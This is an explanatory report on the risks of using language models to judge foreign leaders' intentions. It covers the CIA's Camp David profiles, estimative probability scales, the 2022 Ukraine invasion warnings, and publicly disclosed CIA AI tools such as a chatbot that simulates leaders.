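# Risks of using language models to assess foreign leaders' intentions in intelligence analysis

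## How intelligence agencies assess foreign leaders, and what a language model is

Leadership analysis is the branch of intelligence work that describes foreign leaders and estimates how they will act. Presidents and ministers use it to prepare for summits, negotiations and crises. Much of the work is reading reports from spies, transcripts of intercepted calls, speeches, interviews and memoirs. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, process text far faster than people can, and some agencies now use them to help. How much they can help with the hardest part, judging what a leader intends, depends on how analysts make that judgment and how the models produce their answers. Most of the public record on leadership analysis is American, because the CIA has declassified many of its old profiles and the US government publishes its rules for analysts.

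### From raw reports to a finished assessment

Analysts mostly work from intelligence that others collect. Other officers recruit sources, intercept communications and take satellite photographs, and analysts receive the results as separate reports, alongside diplomats' cables and public material such as speeches and state television. The reports often conflict and vary widely in reliability. A human source may be repeating gossip, a minister on an intercepted call may be guessing what the leader wants, and the leader's speech may be meant for voters at home. The CIA describes the analyst's task in its recruiting material as combining all of this and judging what is happening, why, what might come next and what it means for US interests.

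Agencies call the result "finished intelligence", which can be a written report, a chart or a spoken briefing. A written assessment puts its main judgment first, then gives the evidence, the reasons to trust or doubt it, and the developments that would change the conclusion. The CIA lists the President's Daily Brief among its main products, and the readers are senior officials with little time.

Finished assessments are usually secret. One exception is the yearly report on worldwide threats that the law requires from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) includes the judgment that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in ..." (quoted in Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026).

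### The Camp David profiles

The best-known case of leadership analysis dates from August 1978, when President Jimmy Carter was preparing to host Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, at Camp David, the presidential retreat. On a visit to the CIA that month, he asked its staff how they could help and said he wished to be "steeped in the personalities" of both men. Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who had founded the CIA's centre for studying leaders' personalities and political behaviour, described what followed in *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (1979).

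The centre wrote three papers. A profile of Begin noted his growing rigidity and tendency to oppose. A profile of Sadat, "Sadat's Nobel Prize Complex", described his increasing preoccupation with his place in history and the leverage this could give a negotiator. The third paper compared how the two men thought. Sadat hated detail and liked the big picture, while Begin insisted on legal precision.

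Post's team used all the secret reporting and the published literature, but found interviews with American officials who had dealt with the leaders especially informative. In their cables, officials had focused so heavily on current business that nobody had written down how the leaders bargained. Few US officials knew Begin, so the analysts turned to his two autobiographical books, in which he argues with his Soviet jailers about details of the Soviet legal code. They also watched for changes in language, such as Sadat's much more frequent use of "I" in his statements after he visited Jerusalem in November 1977.

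The CIA also kept shorter biographic profiles, and its *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013) reproduces one each of Sadat and Begin. They start with how to pronounce the leader's name and how to address him, then cover his politics, style and family. According to the Sadat profile, his senior foreign affairs advisers were not always certain what he had in mind, so listening to the people around a leader may not reveal his plans. The Begin profile, from July 1977, records that he opposed any return to Israel's pre-1967 borders and left open only minor concessions in the Sinai and on the Golan Heights. In March 1979 he signed a treaty under which Israel gave back the whole of the Sinai, so the stated position in his profile was a poor guide to what he would eventually accept.

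After spending 13 days with the two men, Carter said he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles. Praise from their most important reader is still weak evidence that they were accurate, because he gave it after the talks had succeeded, and it was reported by Post, whose office wrote the profiles. Nobody can say how the talks would have gone without them. Post himself made the fairly modest claim that most leaders' decisions have several causes, and that personality matters most in unstructured negotiations between leaders from different cultures.

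The Strategist's *Inside the minds of power* (2025) is generally favourable to profiling but points out that any psychological assessment from afar involves speculation and that leaders rarely act alone. In RUSI's *Bringing the Leader Back In* (2025), political psychologist Consuelo Thiers says that the US government scaled back this kind of work after the Cold War and that its present influence is unclear. The CIA was still advertising in 2008 for psychologists and psychiatrists to assess foreign leaders, and it recruits "leadership analysts" to study leaders' worldviews, ambitions and constraints.

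### The visit piece

A more routine product is the "visit piece", a short assessment that the CIA writes before the president meets a foreign leader. In CSIS's *Intelligence Advantage* (2024), Judd Devermont examined 34 declassified daily briefs and other intelligence reports on African leaders from 1961 to 1987. He compared them with 63 policy memos, public statements and press reports to see what came up at the meetings.

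Devermont finds that the best visit pieces cover the leader's personality, what the leader wants from the meeting, the situation at home, the subjects likely to cause friction, and the outlook for the leader or the country. Some even suggested a bargain. In 1985 the CIA thought that Mozambique's president, Samora Machel, might accept a symbolic US naval visit, a defence attaché at the US embassy and more balanced votes at the United Nations in return for more American aid.

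The results were mixed. Analysts correctly told Richard Nixon that Zaire's Mobutu Sese Seko wanted to look independent while staying on good terms with Washington. In the 1980s they repeatedly listed Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) as a likely topic for meetings with its neighbours' leaders, but Devermont found no sign that it came up. He also counts their late 1983 warning that Sudan's Jaafar Nimeiri was vulnerable to a coup as a miss. Nimeiri fell some 16 months later, so the analysts had reason to worry, but they seem not to have convinced Ronald Reagan.

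Devermont's comparison uses incomplete, heavily redacted files. It also mostly tests whether the CIA predicted the topics of a conversation, which is easier than predicting a leader's decision.

### Probability and confidence

Forecasts about leaders are uncertain, and ordinary words convey uncertainty badly. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent describes learning this as a senior CIA estimator. In March 1951 the agencies judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind, he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

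Kent drew up a table that matched words to odds, and met years of resistance. The US agencies now have an official scale in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which also sets nine standards of analytic tradecraft, the working rules for sourcing and arguing a judgment. When analysts express a likelihood, they must use these terms:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
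|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts can also state their confidence in a judgment, normally as low, moderate or high. Confidence describes the basis for the estimate of an event's probability, including the number and quality of the sources, the soundness of the reasoning and how well the analyst understands the subject. For example, the best estimate of the chance of heads may be 50 percent both for a coin that has been tossed a thousand times with even results and for a coin that a stranger has just taken from a pocket. But ten heads in a row should change the estimate for the stranger's coin far more. When confidence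 is low, the next report could change the estimate a lot.

Under ICD 203, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule followed complaints from senior readers who could not tell the two apart. A paper from the National Intelligence University, the US agencies' own college, gives the made-up example "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow," followed by a separate sentence that states moderate confidence and the reasons for it. On the official scale, "probably" means a chance of 55 to 80 percent. The paper also calls it nonsensical to pair "almost certainly" with low confidence. Evidence thin enough to warrant low confidence cannot support a likelihood of 95 percent, so the two measures are not fully independent.

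This distinction was central to a dispute over a judgment about a leader's aim. In 2016 US agencies judged that Vladimir Putin had sought to help Donald Trump win that year's presidential election. The CIA and the FBI held this judgment with high confidence and the National Security Agency with moderate confidence. In May 2025 the CIA's director ordered the study that became CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025). The reviewers questioned the "high confidence" level but did not overturn the conclusion, according to TRT World's *CIA challenges probe into Russia's support for Trump in 2016 election* (2025).

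Practice is looser than the directive. The National Intelligence University paper, written around 2019, criticized ICD 203 for never defining the confidence levels, so agencies used different criteria and most products seemed to default to "moderate". A former analyst estimates in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote or edited used the framework. Even when analysts use the framework correctly, readers may learn little. In the 2026 threat assessment, as Stephanie Yang of CNN reported, the agencies wrote that Beijing "almost certainly will consider a variety of factors" before using force against Taiwan, which hardly anyone would dispute. They attached no likelihood term to their judgment about an invasion in 2027, which readers care about much more.

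### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. Developers run passages from a huge collection of web pages, books, news and computer code through the model, compare its probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, including text about foreign leaders. What it has learned about Sadat is stored in the same billions of numbers as everything else, not in separate documents with their sources attached, and there is usually no way to trace a statement back to a particular page.

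A second stage of training turns this text-predicting model into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for responses that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. This teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and work through a problem in steps. Training then stops, and the model has no information about later events unless somebody supplies it.

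A prompt is the text that a language model receives before it answers. It can include a question, instructions, a role to play and long documents. Depending on the prompt, the same model can summarise a cable or imitate a prime minister without retraining. Retrieval software fills in part of the prompt automatically by searching a collection, such as the public web or an agency's secret files, and adding the passages it finds.

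A small test in the CSIS paper suggests why retrieval matters. In 2024 Devermont asked four chatbots what Kenya's president, William Ruto, might raise at a coming meeting with Joe Biden. Anthropic's Claude mentioned a US–Kenya free trade agreement under negotiation, but there was no such negotiation. The two governments had opened trade talks in 2020 and later dropped them, so the answer probably came from old training text. Those chatbots are several generations old, and current ones can usually search the web. Their answers still depend on which documents the search returns and whether the model reads them correctly.

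The same question can also get different answers from the same model, mainly because the software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw. Suppose a model has written "The president will" and gives "sign" a probability of 60 percent, "delay" 30 percent and "refuse" 10 percent. In about three runs out of ten it will write "delay", and the rest of the answer, including the reasons, will build on that word. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how much the draw favours the front-runner. If $p_i$ is the original probability of token $i$, the adjusted probability is

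$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$ they become roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent, and when $T$ is close to zero the model picks "sign" almost every time. Small changes in the wording of the question, the retrieved documents or the model version can also change the answer.

The 60 percent in this example measures how the model tends to continue a sentence, not how likely the president is to sign. A user who wants a forecast has to ask for one, and the model generates that number as text too. Only comparing many such numbers with what later happened can show whether they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

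### Four jobs for a model

In leadership analysis a language model can do four jobs:

- Summarise reporting. The model condenses cables, transcripts and press coverage into a few paragraphs, or drafts a basic profile. Devermont suggests using AI to profile a visiting leader's whole delegation while analysts concentrate on the leader.
- Score a leader's language. Post's team noticed Sadat's growing use of "I". Political psychologists have since developed formal methods, such as Leadership Trait Analysis, that turn a leader's words into scores for traits like distrust or the need for power. A model can apply a scoring scheme to thousands of speeches.
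- Speak as the leader. A simulated leader is a model instructed, and usually supplied with documents, to answer as a particular leader would. The CIA has built a chatbot of this kind.
- Forecast an action. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief asked ChatGPT how likely Russia and Ukraine were to reach a peace deal and got "possible", or 30 to 50 percent on a scale of the analyst's own design. The analyst's advice was to set such an answer beside the human estimate and argue about the difference.

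## What an intention is, and how far anyone can know it

A forecast of what a leader will do usually rests on a judgment about the leader's intention, meaning what he or she has decided or plans to do. People often use the word more loosely, so someone who says that a president "intends" to attack a neighbour may only mean that his army is strong enough, or that he is aggressive and has made threats, all of which can be true even if he has decided nothing.

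Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 shows the difference. Much of the public detail about the intelligence that preceded it comes from *THE PHONE CALL* (Taipei Times, 2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on interviews with more than 100 insiders in Ukraine, Russia, the US and Europe. Many spoke anonymously, and all spoke with hindsight.

| Concept | What it covers | Russia in 2021–22 |
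|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the leader is able to do | Tens of thousands of troops close to Ukraine's border |
| Disposition | How the leader tends to think and act | Growing hostility to the US, NATO and the EU |
| Stated policy | What the leader says he will do | An assurance to France's president that Russia would not escalate |
| Intention | What the leader has decided or plans to do | Take Kyiv and replace the government |
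| Action | What the leader does, and how it turns out | A full-scale invasion that failed to take Kyiv |

Russia could have used the troops for a bluff, a limited attack in the eastern Donbas region or a march on Kyiv. Vladimir Putin's disposition did not point to a specific plan either. According to RUSI, psychological profiles showed his beliefs becoming more adversarial by the Georgian war of 2008, and much more so after he annexed Crimea in 2014. He did not order an invasion on this scale until eight years later, so the profiles would have been little help in predicting its timing.

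Leaders also don't always act on their intentions, which makes judgments about those intentions hard to grade. In April 2021 US agencies had intelligence that Putin might use a speech to make the case for military action in Ukraine. President Joe Biden phoned him and proposed a summit. The speech was milder than expected, and a day later the Russian army announced that its exercises near the border were over. Perhaps the call changed Putin's mind, or perhaps he had never planned to attack that spring. Anyone who had forecast a war would have been wrong either way, but might still have been right about his intention.

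Many intentions are also conditional. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013), sorts adversaries into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo powers. Opportunists want more power and may have plans ready, but hold back while they expect to lose a lot by acting. An analyst who says that an opportunist "intends" to attack needs to say under what conditions.

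### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence officers distinguish secrets from mysteries. A secret is a fact that somebody knows and that a spy, an intercept or a photograph could in principle reveal. A mystery has no answer yet because it depends on choices and events still to come. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, explains the distinction in *Risks and Riddles*, in Smithsonian magazine, where he calls secrets "puzzles". The number of Soviet missiles was a puzzle, and the US spent billions of dollars on satellites and other systems to solve such puzzles. More information does not solve a mystery in the same way, so analysts can only identify the factors that matter and judge how they might interact.

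A leader's intention can be a secret or a mystery. Once a president has decided to invade, his intention is a secret. While he is still deciding, it is a mystery, and even a spy close to him could report only that he is undecided and which way he seems to lean. How he would respond to an event that has not happened yet may be a mystery even to him. Often the two are mixed. For example, a general staff's war plan is a secret, but the president may not yet have decided whether to use it.

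Outsiders may not know whether a leader is hiding a decision or has yet to make one. By December 2021 the US and Britain had a reasonably clear picture of Russia's war plan but no solid evidence that Putin had decided to carry it out. The CIA never established when he made up his mind. Some of its analysts later concluded that he most likely did so in the first half of 2020, when he changed the constitution so that he could stay in power and then spent months in isolation reading Russian history. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) instead endorses the American view at the time, that he would not decide until the last minute. He may have chosen the goal early and given the order late. But if the 2020 date is right, he had already decided by January 2022, when officials were still waiting for him to do so.

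Treverton's example is Iraq before the 2003 war, when US intelligence treated Saddam Hussein's weapons as a puzzle and got the answer wrong. Treverton suggests that treating them as a mystery might have led analysts to ask whether Saddam feared his neighbours more than the US, and so boasted of weapons he did not have. Whether Iraq had the weapons was still a puzzle, because the question had a definite answer. But the example shows that analysts may misread physical evidence if they never ask what the leader wants others to believe.

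### The case that intentions are unknowable

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato makes the pessimistic case in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021). He asks whether one great power can ever be confident that another means it no harm. His argument, as Irfan (2023) sets it out in a review of the book, runs roughly as follows:

1. Intentions are private. They exist in the minds of a few decision-makers, and other governments have almost no first-hand access to them.
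2. The second-hand evidence is unreliable. Other governments can study a leader's declarations, interests and actions, but leaders have strong reasons to conceal their plans, and peaceful and aggressive leaders can produce much the same evidence.
3. Intentions can change. A government that somehow knew a rival's present plans would still not know next year's.
4. Great powers therefore cannot be confident of one another's intentions, and they compete for security.

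Rosato tests this claim on cases that seem to contradict it because historians have seen real trust in them. They include Germany and Russia under Bismarck, Britain and the US around 1900, and the US and the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. In each case, he finds that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other. Choosing hard cases makes the history more persuasive, but it mainly shows that governments were uncertain, which is weaker than showing that they could not have known more.

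The premises also vary in strength with the question. Privacy is a serious obstacle when a leader can act alone and quickly, for instance by walking out of talks. A large invasion requires thousands of people to move fuel, ammunition and field hospitals, even if most of them don't know why. Change matters a great deal over ten years and much less over the next two weeks. (Two weeks is often the period that officials ask about.)

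Theorists of "costly signals" have long disputed the second premise. They argue that words reveal little because anyone can say them, but that an action that requires a large sacrifice or is hard to reverse can distinguish peaceful leaders from aggressive ones. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have both developed versions of this idea. They and two other scholars replied to an earlier article by Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015).

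Irfan raises a different objection, that intentions belong to individual minds and Rosato does not fully explain how those of a few leaders add up to the intention of a state. This matters little where one person decides, but a divided cabinet may have no common intention until the ministers meet and vote.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Governments judge intentions anyway, and Yarhi-Milo has studied how. Her book *Knowing the Adversary* and shorter 2013 article cover British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. For the article, she drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Her explanation, which she calls "selective attention," is that people notice and believe different signs depending on their expectations and jobs.

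Political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues gave weight to Hitler's private assurances, and Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped change his view of Soviet aims. Actions that required large sacrifices often failed to settle arguments. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still saw the Soviets as mere opportunists after they invaded Afghanistan, and Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, still saw them as expansionist despite Gorbachev's major concessions.

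Intelligence services preferred to count weapons, which they were good at. In April 1938 Britain's chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. The British case is a weak test of this claim, as Yarhi-Milo acknowledges, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence. The American estimates were circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions.

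Yarhi-Milo shows that much of the disagreement came from the observers. Officials who interpreted the same events differently would probably still have disagreed if they had had more reports. This does not refute Rosato, because she deliberately leaves aside whether the assessments were correct, and the officials' disagreements over costly actions fit his claim that the evidence is ambiguous.

### How a probability moves

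The better answer to Rosato is that governments rarely need the confidence he asks for. A foreign ministry deciding whether to evacuate an embassy can act on a probability. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising that probability when new evidence is inconclusive.

Take an invented case. Analysts start with a 5 percent chance that a leader will attack a neighbour within three months. They then learn that he has moved blood supplies to the border. From past crises they estimate that this signal appears before 90 percent of attacks, but also in 15 percent of similar crises that end without one. The revised probability is

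$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{signal})=\frac{0.90\times 0.05}{0.90\times 0.05+0.15\times 0.95}=\frac{0.045}{0.1875}=0.24$$

Out of 1,000 such crises, 50 would end in an attack, and the signal would appear in 45 of those. It would also appear in about 143 of the 950 that end peacefully. So roughly three in four signals would be false alarms, even though the signal precedes nine attacks in ten.

On the official American scale, 24 percent counts as "unlikely", but it is almost five times the starting figure of 5 percent and can justify action. The government should prepare early if doing so would avert losses worth more than about four times the cost, compared with 20 times at 5 percent.

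The result depends heavily on the 15 percent, the false-alarm rate:

| How often the signal appears without an attack | Probability of attack after the signal |
|---|---|
| 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 15% | 24% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 9% |

An error in the other rate matters less here. If the signal appears before only 70 percent of attacks instead of 90, the answer falls from 24 to 20 percent. The false-alarm rate is also harder to estimate. Wars are well documented, while crises that ended without war get much less study, and people disagree about which of them were comparable. The leader can also raise the false-alarm rate on purpose by rehearsing, as Egypt did before it attacked Israel in October 1973.

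In these terms, Rosato's second premise means that a signal is as common before peace as before war, so seeing it leaves the probability at 5 percent. Analysts have to check this for each signal, because it is nearly true of a friendly speech but much less true of blood supplies.

The starting probability also matters. An analyst who began at 30 percent and accepted the same two rates would end at 72 percent. Two intelligence services can therefore agree about every report, reason correctly and still give their governments opposite advice.

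### What divided the services in 2022

Something like this happened before the invasion of Ukraine. The Americans and British had satellite images of the build-up, signs of a programme to expand Russia's reserves, and intercepted military messages that did not mention an invasion but made little sense without one. They never had a single document that revealed the plan. In January 2022 the US also learned that Russian troops would attack from several directions, including Belarus, that airborne forces would land at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv, and that there was a plan to assassinate Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskiy.

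French and German intelligence thought Russia's troop build-up was a bluff to put pressure on Ukraine. France's ambassador in Kyiv, Etienne de Poncins, later said that his side had the same information about the troops, "but we differed in our analysis of what was in Putin's head". A British defence intelligence official said the French and Germans had started from the question "Why would he?" and the British from "Why wouldn't he?"

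The European sceptics had a reasonable argument. A Western service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10 percent of Ukrainians would fight. Even that would have meant about four million people, far too many for the force on the border, so the sceptics concluded that an invasion would probably fail and that Putin would not try it. They were right about the military problem but wrong to assume that Putin saw it too. American analysts had made a similar inference in September 1962, when they judged that Moscow was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba.

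The Americans and British made the opposite error, reading the intention correctly but misjudging the outcome. The Intercept (2022) reported that US intelligence had predicted Kyiv would fall in a week or two at most. The CIA was already planning how to support an insurgency against the occupiers. The misjudgment came partly from relying too much on Russia's own estimates of its forces, which Russian officers have strong incentives to exaggerate.

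Personal contact did not settle whether Putin would invade either. In November 2021 William Burns, the CIA's director, went to Moscow, where he spoke to Putin by phone and had three hostile meetings with his security chiefs. When Burns returned, Biden asked him whether Putin was going to invade, and he said yes. In February 2022 Emmanuel Macron spent six hours with Putin and said he had secured an assurance against escalation.

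Not everyone had the same evidence. De Poncins was talking about troops, but the Americans could also see detailed Russian planning for a new political order in Ukraine. They shared more than usual but often hid the sources of their most sensitive material. One European foreign minister recalled the message as "You have to take our word for it." An ally who doesn't know the source can't judge how often such a source is wrong, and many Europeans remembered the false case for war in Iraq. Evidence did change some minds. Poland's service had dismissed the troops in Belarus as badly equipped recruits meant to distract Ukraine, but it revised its view in the last two weeks, partly because of new intelligence about them.

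Interpretation seems to have mattered more than unequal access to sources. The Taipei Times reports that, after months of briefings, Paris and Berlin still rejected the idea of a full-scale attack on Kyiv hours before it began. Unequal access made the sceptics' position easier to defend, but it does not explain why they held it for so long.

### What more text can reveal

No public account of the 2022 warnings credits a language model, so any lesson for such models is an inference. They look most useful where a secret has left many small written traces. No intercepted message mentioned the invasion, and analysts had to piece together a pattern from fragments. A model can search far more messages, procurement notices and social media posts than people can. Treverton notes that before the attacks of 11 September 2001, warnings from FBI agents in Minneapolis and Phoenix went unexplored among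 too many other threat reports. Sorting text faster might help prevent that kind of failure, provided the model does not filter out unusual reports.

Models could also help estimate the false-alarm rate. A team could have one search decades of cables and newspapers for troop build-ups that ended without fighting, which would give the 15 percent figure a firmer basis, though people would still have to decide which crises were comparable. When the question is about a leader's stated policy or disposition, the leader's words are themselves the evidence, and a model can track how they change over many years.

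More text helps much less when hardly anyone has put the intention into words. Two well-connected Russian sources said that Putin did not tell his foreign minister Sergei Lavrov, his spokesman Dmitry Peskov, or Dmitry Kozak, who handled Ukraine for him, that he planned to invade. A model given everything Lavrov wrote and said that winter would have had only the words of a man who did not know the plan. Kozak spoke often with Zelenskiy's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, who thought an invasion unlikely. If Kozak reassured Yermak, he probably believed what he said, so even a perfect test for lying would have found nothing.

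A large volume of text can also mislead analysts when many articles repeat the same signal. In the invented example, a hundred articles repeating the first signal should leave the probability at 24 percent, whereas a second, independent signal with the same two rates would raise it to 65 percent. Yarhi-Milo's finding suggests a related danger for intelligence agencies. They relied on weapons counts partly because they were good at counting weapons, and they could come to rely on leaders' words for the same reason once large amounts of text become easy to process.

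Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that human spies will become more valuable as AI makes technical collection cheap and fabrication easy. The Ukrainian case only partly supports him. People who saw the evidence said that much of the key intelligence could have come from satellites and intercepts, and one of them "detected" no human source. A spy is most useful when a leader has told a few people his decision and written nothing down. If the leader has not yet decided, even a spy has no decision to report, and analysts must estimate what he would do under different conditions.

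## What agencies are known to do with language models, and what is proposed

Intelligence agencies rarely describe their own tools, so the public record is incomplete and varies widely in strength. Officials have described a few working tools on the record, and this section calls these disclosed uses. Reported uses are based on claims by journalists, researchers or the company selling the product. Patents and tenders are only indirect evidence that somebody is using a tool, and proposals describe tools that somebody would like to build.

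| Tool or plan | Evidence | Job |
|---|---|---|
| CIA chatbot that imitates foreign leaders | Disclosed use | Speak as the leader |
| Osiris, an assistant for US analysts | Disclosed use | Summarise reporting |
| The CIA's first AI-generated report | Disclosed use | Unclear |
| AI "coworkers" for CIA analysts | Proposal (official plan) | Summarise reporting, draft judgments |
| Rhombus Power's forecast of the invasion of Ukraine | Reported use | Forecast an action |
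| Chinese military tools for public sources | Inference | Summarise reporting |
| Crisis simulator from the Chinese company TRS | Seller's claim | Forecast an action |
| GoLaxy's profiles of US politicians | Reported use | Summarise reporting |
| "Emergent Intelligence" | Proposal | Forecast an action, then influence it |

No agency seems to have said publicly that it uses a language model to score a leader's language.

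### The CIA's virtual leaders

The CIA's chatbot is the most direct public evidence that an agency uses a language model for leadership analysis. The main account is The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article from January of that year. Analysts can question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The CIA developed the tool over the two years before the article. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, said it was already in production, so it was more than a prototype.

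The article presents the chatbot as an aid to a long-standing task, building profiles that can predict how leaders will behave. Analysts build those profiles from spies' reports and public information, but the article does not say whether the chatbot draws on the same material. This matters because a chatbot given only Vladimir Putin's public statements from early 2022 would probably have denied any plan to invade Ukraine. One that also had intercepted military messages might have answered differently, though even those messages did not mention an invasion.

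The CIA has not said which leaders the tool covers, which model it runs on, or whether its answers have influenced a finished assessment. It has published no accuracy figures. Mulchandani praised the chatbot as an app that the agency had put into use in a "cheaper, faster fashion", and much of the article is about making it easier for companies to sell software to the CIA. His praise concerns how the agency buys and builds software, and is not evidence that a virtual president answers as the real one would.

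A simulated leader needs to be more accurate for forecasting than for practising negotiations. Before Camp David, an American negotiator could have practised on a virtual Menachem Begin who quibbled over every legal phrase, and this might have helped even if many of the details were wrong. But if asked whether Begin would give up the whole of the Sinai, a chatbot built on his 1977 profile would probably have said no, and he agreed to do so at Camp David. Officials have not said which of these uses they have in mind, or described the choices involved in building and testing a simulated leader.

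In May 2024, Mulchandani told the Associated Press that a different tool, Osiris, was the only large language model in wide use that the CIA had made public (Bajak, 2024, *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*). According to the Times, the agency had by then been developing the leader chatbot for more than a year. A tool's absence from the public record is therefore weak evidence that it does not exist. A tool that was in use in January 2025 may also have since been replaced or dropped.

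### From Osiris to AI "coworkers"

Osiris is an assistant for public and commercially available material. In 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). It writes summaries with notes on their sources, and analysts can ask follow-up questions. It ran on several companies' models, which Mulchandani would not name. He called summarising the most important use of language models at the CIA, because no analyst could read everything the agency collected from the world's media.

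He was more cautious about using models for judgment. He said models that invent things are like a "crazy, drunk friend" who may start an original line of thought but should not design an aeroplane. Experts would still decide how far to trust a report and the person who supplied it, he said, and the CIA did not have machines replicate that work. He declined to say whether the agency was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks.

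The CIA's ambitions have since grown. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, described them on 9 April 2026 at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that campaigns for faster adoption of AI. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. That count is a poor measure of how much analysts use AI. According to Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), the CIA "tested" these projects, and Ellis's examples were translation and processing large datasets.

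Ellis also said that within a couple of years all of the agency's analytic platforms would have AI "coworkers", a classified form of generative AI. They would spot trends, test conclusions, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and help draft key judgments. He added that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having it help draft key judgments, which may be all that a busy official reads. If a model's draft calls an attack "likely" and the analyst would have written "roughly even chance", someone has to notice the difference and object. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, with people still making the key decisions.

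His most striking disclosure was that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The accounts disagree about what this means:

- Simple News Channel calls it the agency's first "autonomous" intelligence report.
- Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes furthest and says that nobody was involved in writing it.
- The organiser's own summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls it "AI-assisted", which could describe a human draft that a model tidied up.
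- An attendee's blog post, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs spies.

If the blog post is right, the report may not have been an assessment. The Directorate of Operations mainly sends out raw reports of what sources have said. Turning an officer's notes into a standard report is a writing task that a model could do well without judging anyone's intentions. But the blog is a weak source for such an important detail, and Ellis made the announcement in a speech largely about analysis. The report's subject and the extent of human checking are not public.

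Ellis also said that the CIA would use several suppliers because it could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI. He was speaking during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over restrictions on the company's models. Using several suppliers protects the agency from losing access, but two models given the same documents can answer differently, so switching suppliers could make a simulated leader appear to change policy.

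Officials' tone has changed along with the plans. In 2024 John Beieler, who led AI work at the office overseeing the US agencies, told Bajak that he did not want to deploy a model quickly and discover unexpected behaviour two or three years later. On 30 June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", since no approach is risk-free (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). Buying a major new technology used to take up to two years, plus at least nine months for a security assessment. Ratcliffe wants most purchases done within six months, and said the CIA had made nearly 400 in half a year.

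Experimenting and correcting works well when mistakes show up quickly. Users of a bad translation tool will notice its errors within days. A tool that misjudges leaders' intentions might go uncorrected for years, because leaders change their minds and governments act on warnings, so nobody can be sure which judgments were wrong. Ratcliffe said that good intelligence will always need good judgment and that only people can decide which path to follow, but he did not say how the CIA would measure whether a tool had improved that judgment.

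### A contractor's forecast of the war in Ukraine

Bajak also reports that the American contractor Rhombus Power, working for an unnamed US government client, used generative AI to estimate whether Russia would invade Ukraine, and that it predicted a full-scale attack with 80 percent certainty four months ahead, in late October 2021. A written forecast of 80 percent from that October would be impressive, because French and German intelligence still rejected the idea of a full-scale attack on Kyiv in February 2022.

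One success shows little about a forecasting system, though. The outbreak of war favoured Rhombus over a rival that always answers 50 percent by a ratio of only 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1. Ten such successes with no failures would favour it by about 110 to 1, but the company has every reason to mention its successes first. To judge whether the 80 percent figure was reliable, an outsider would need every forecast the system made, including those for crises that ended peacefully.

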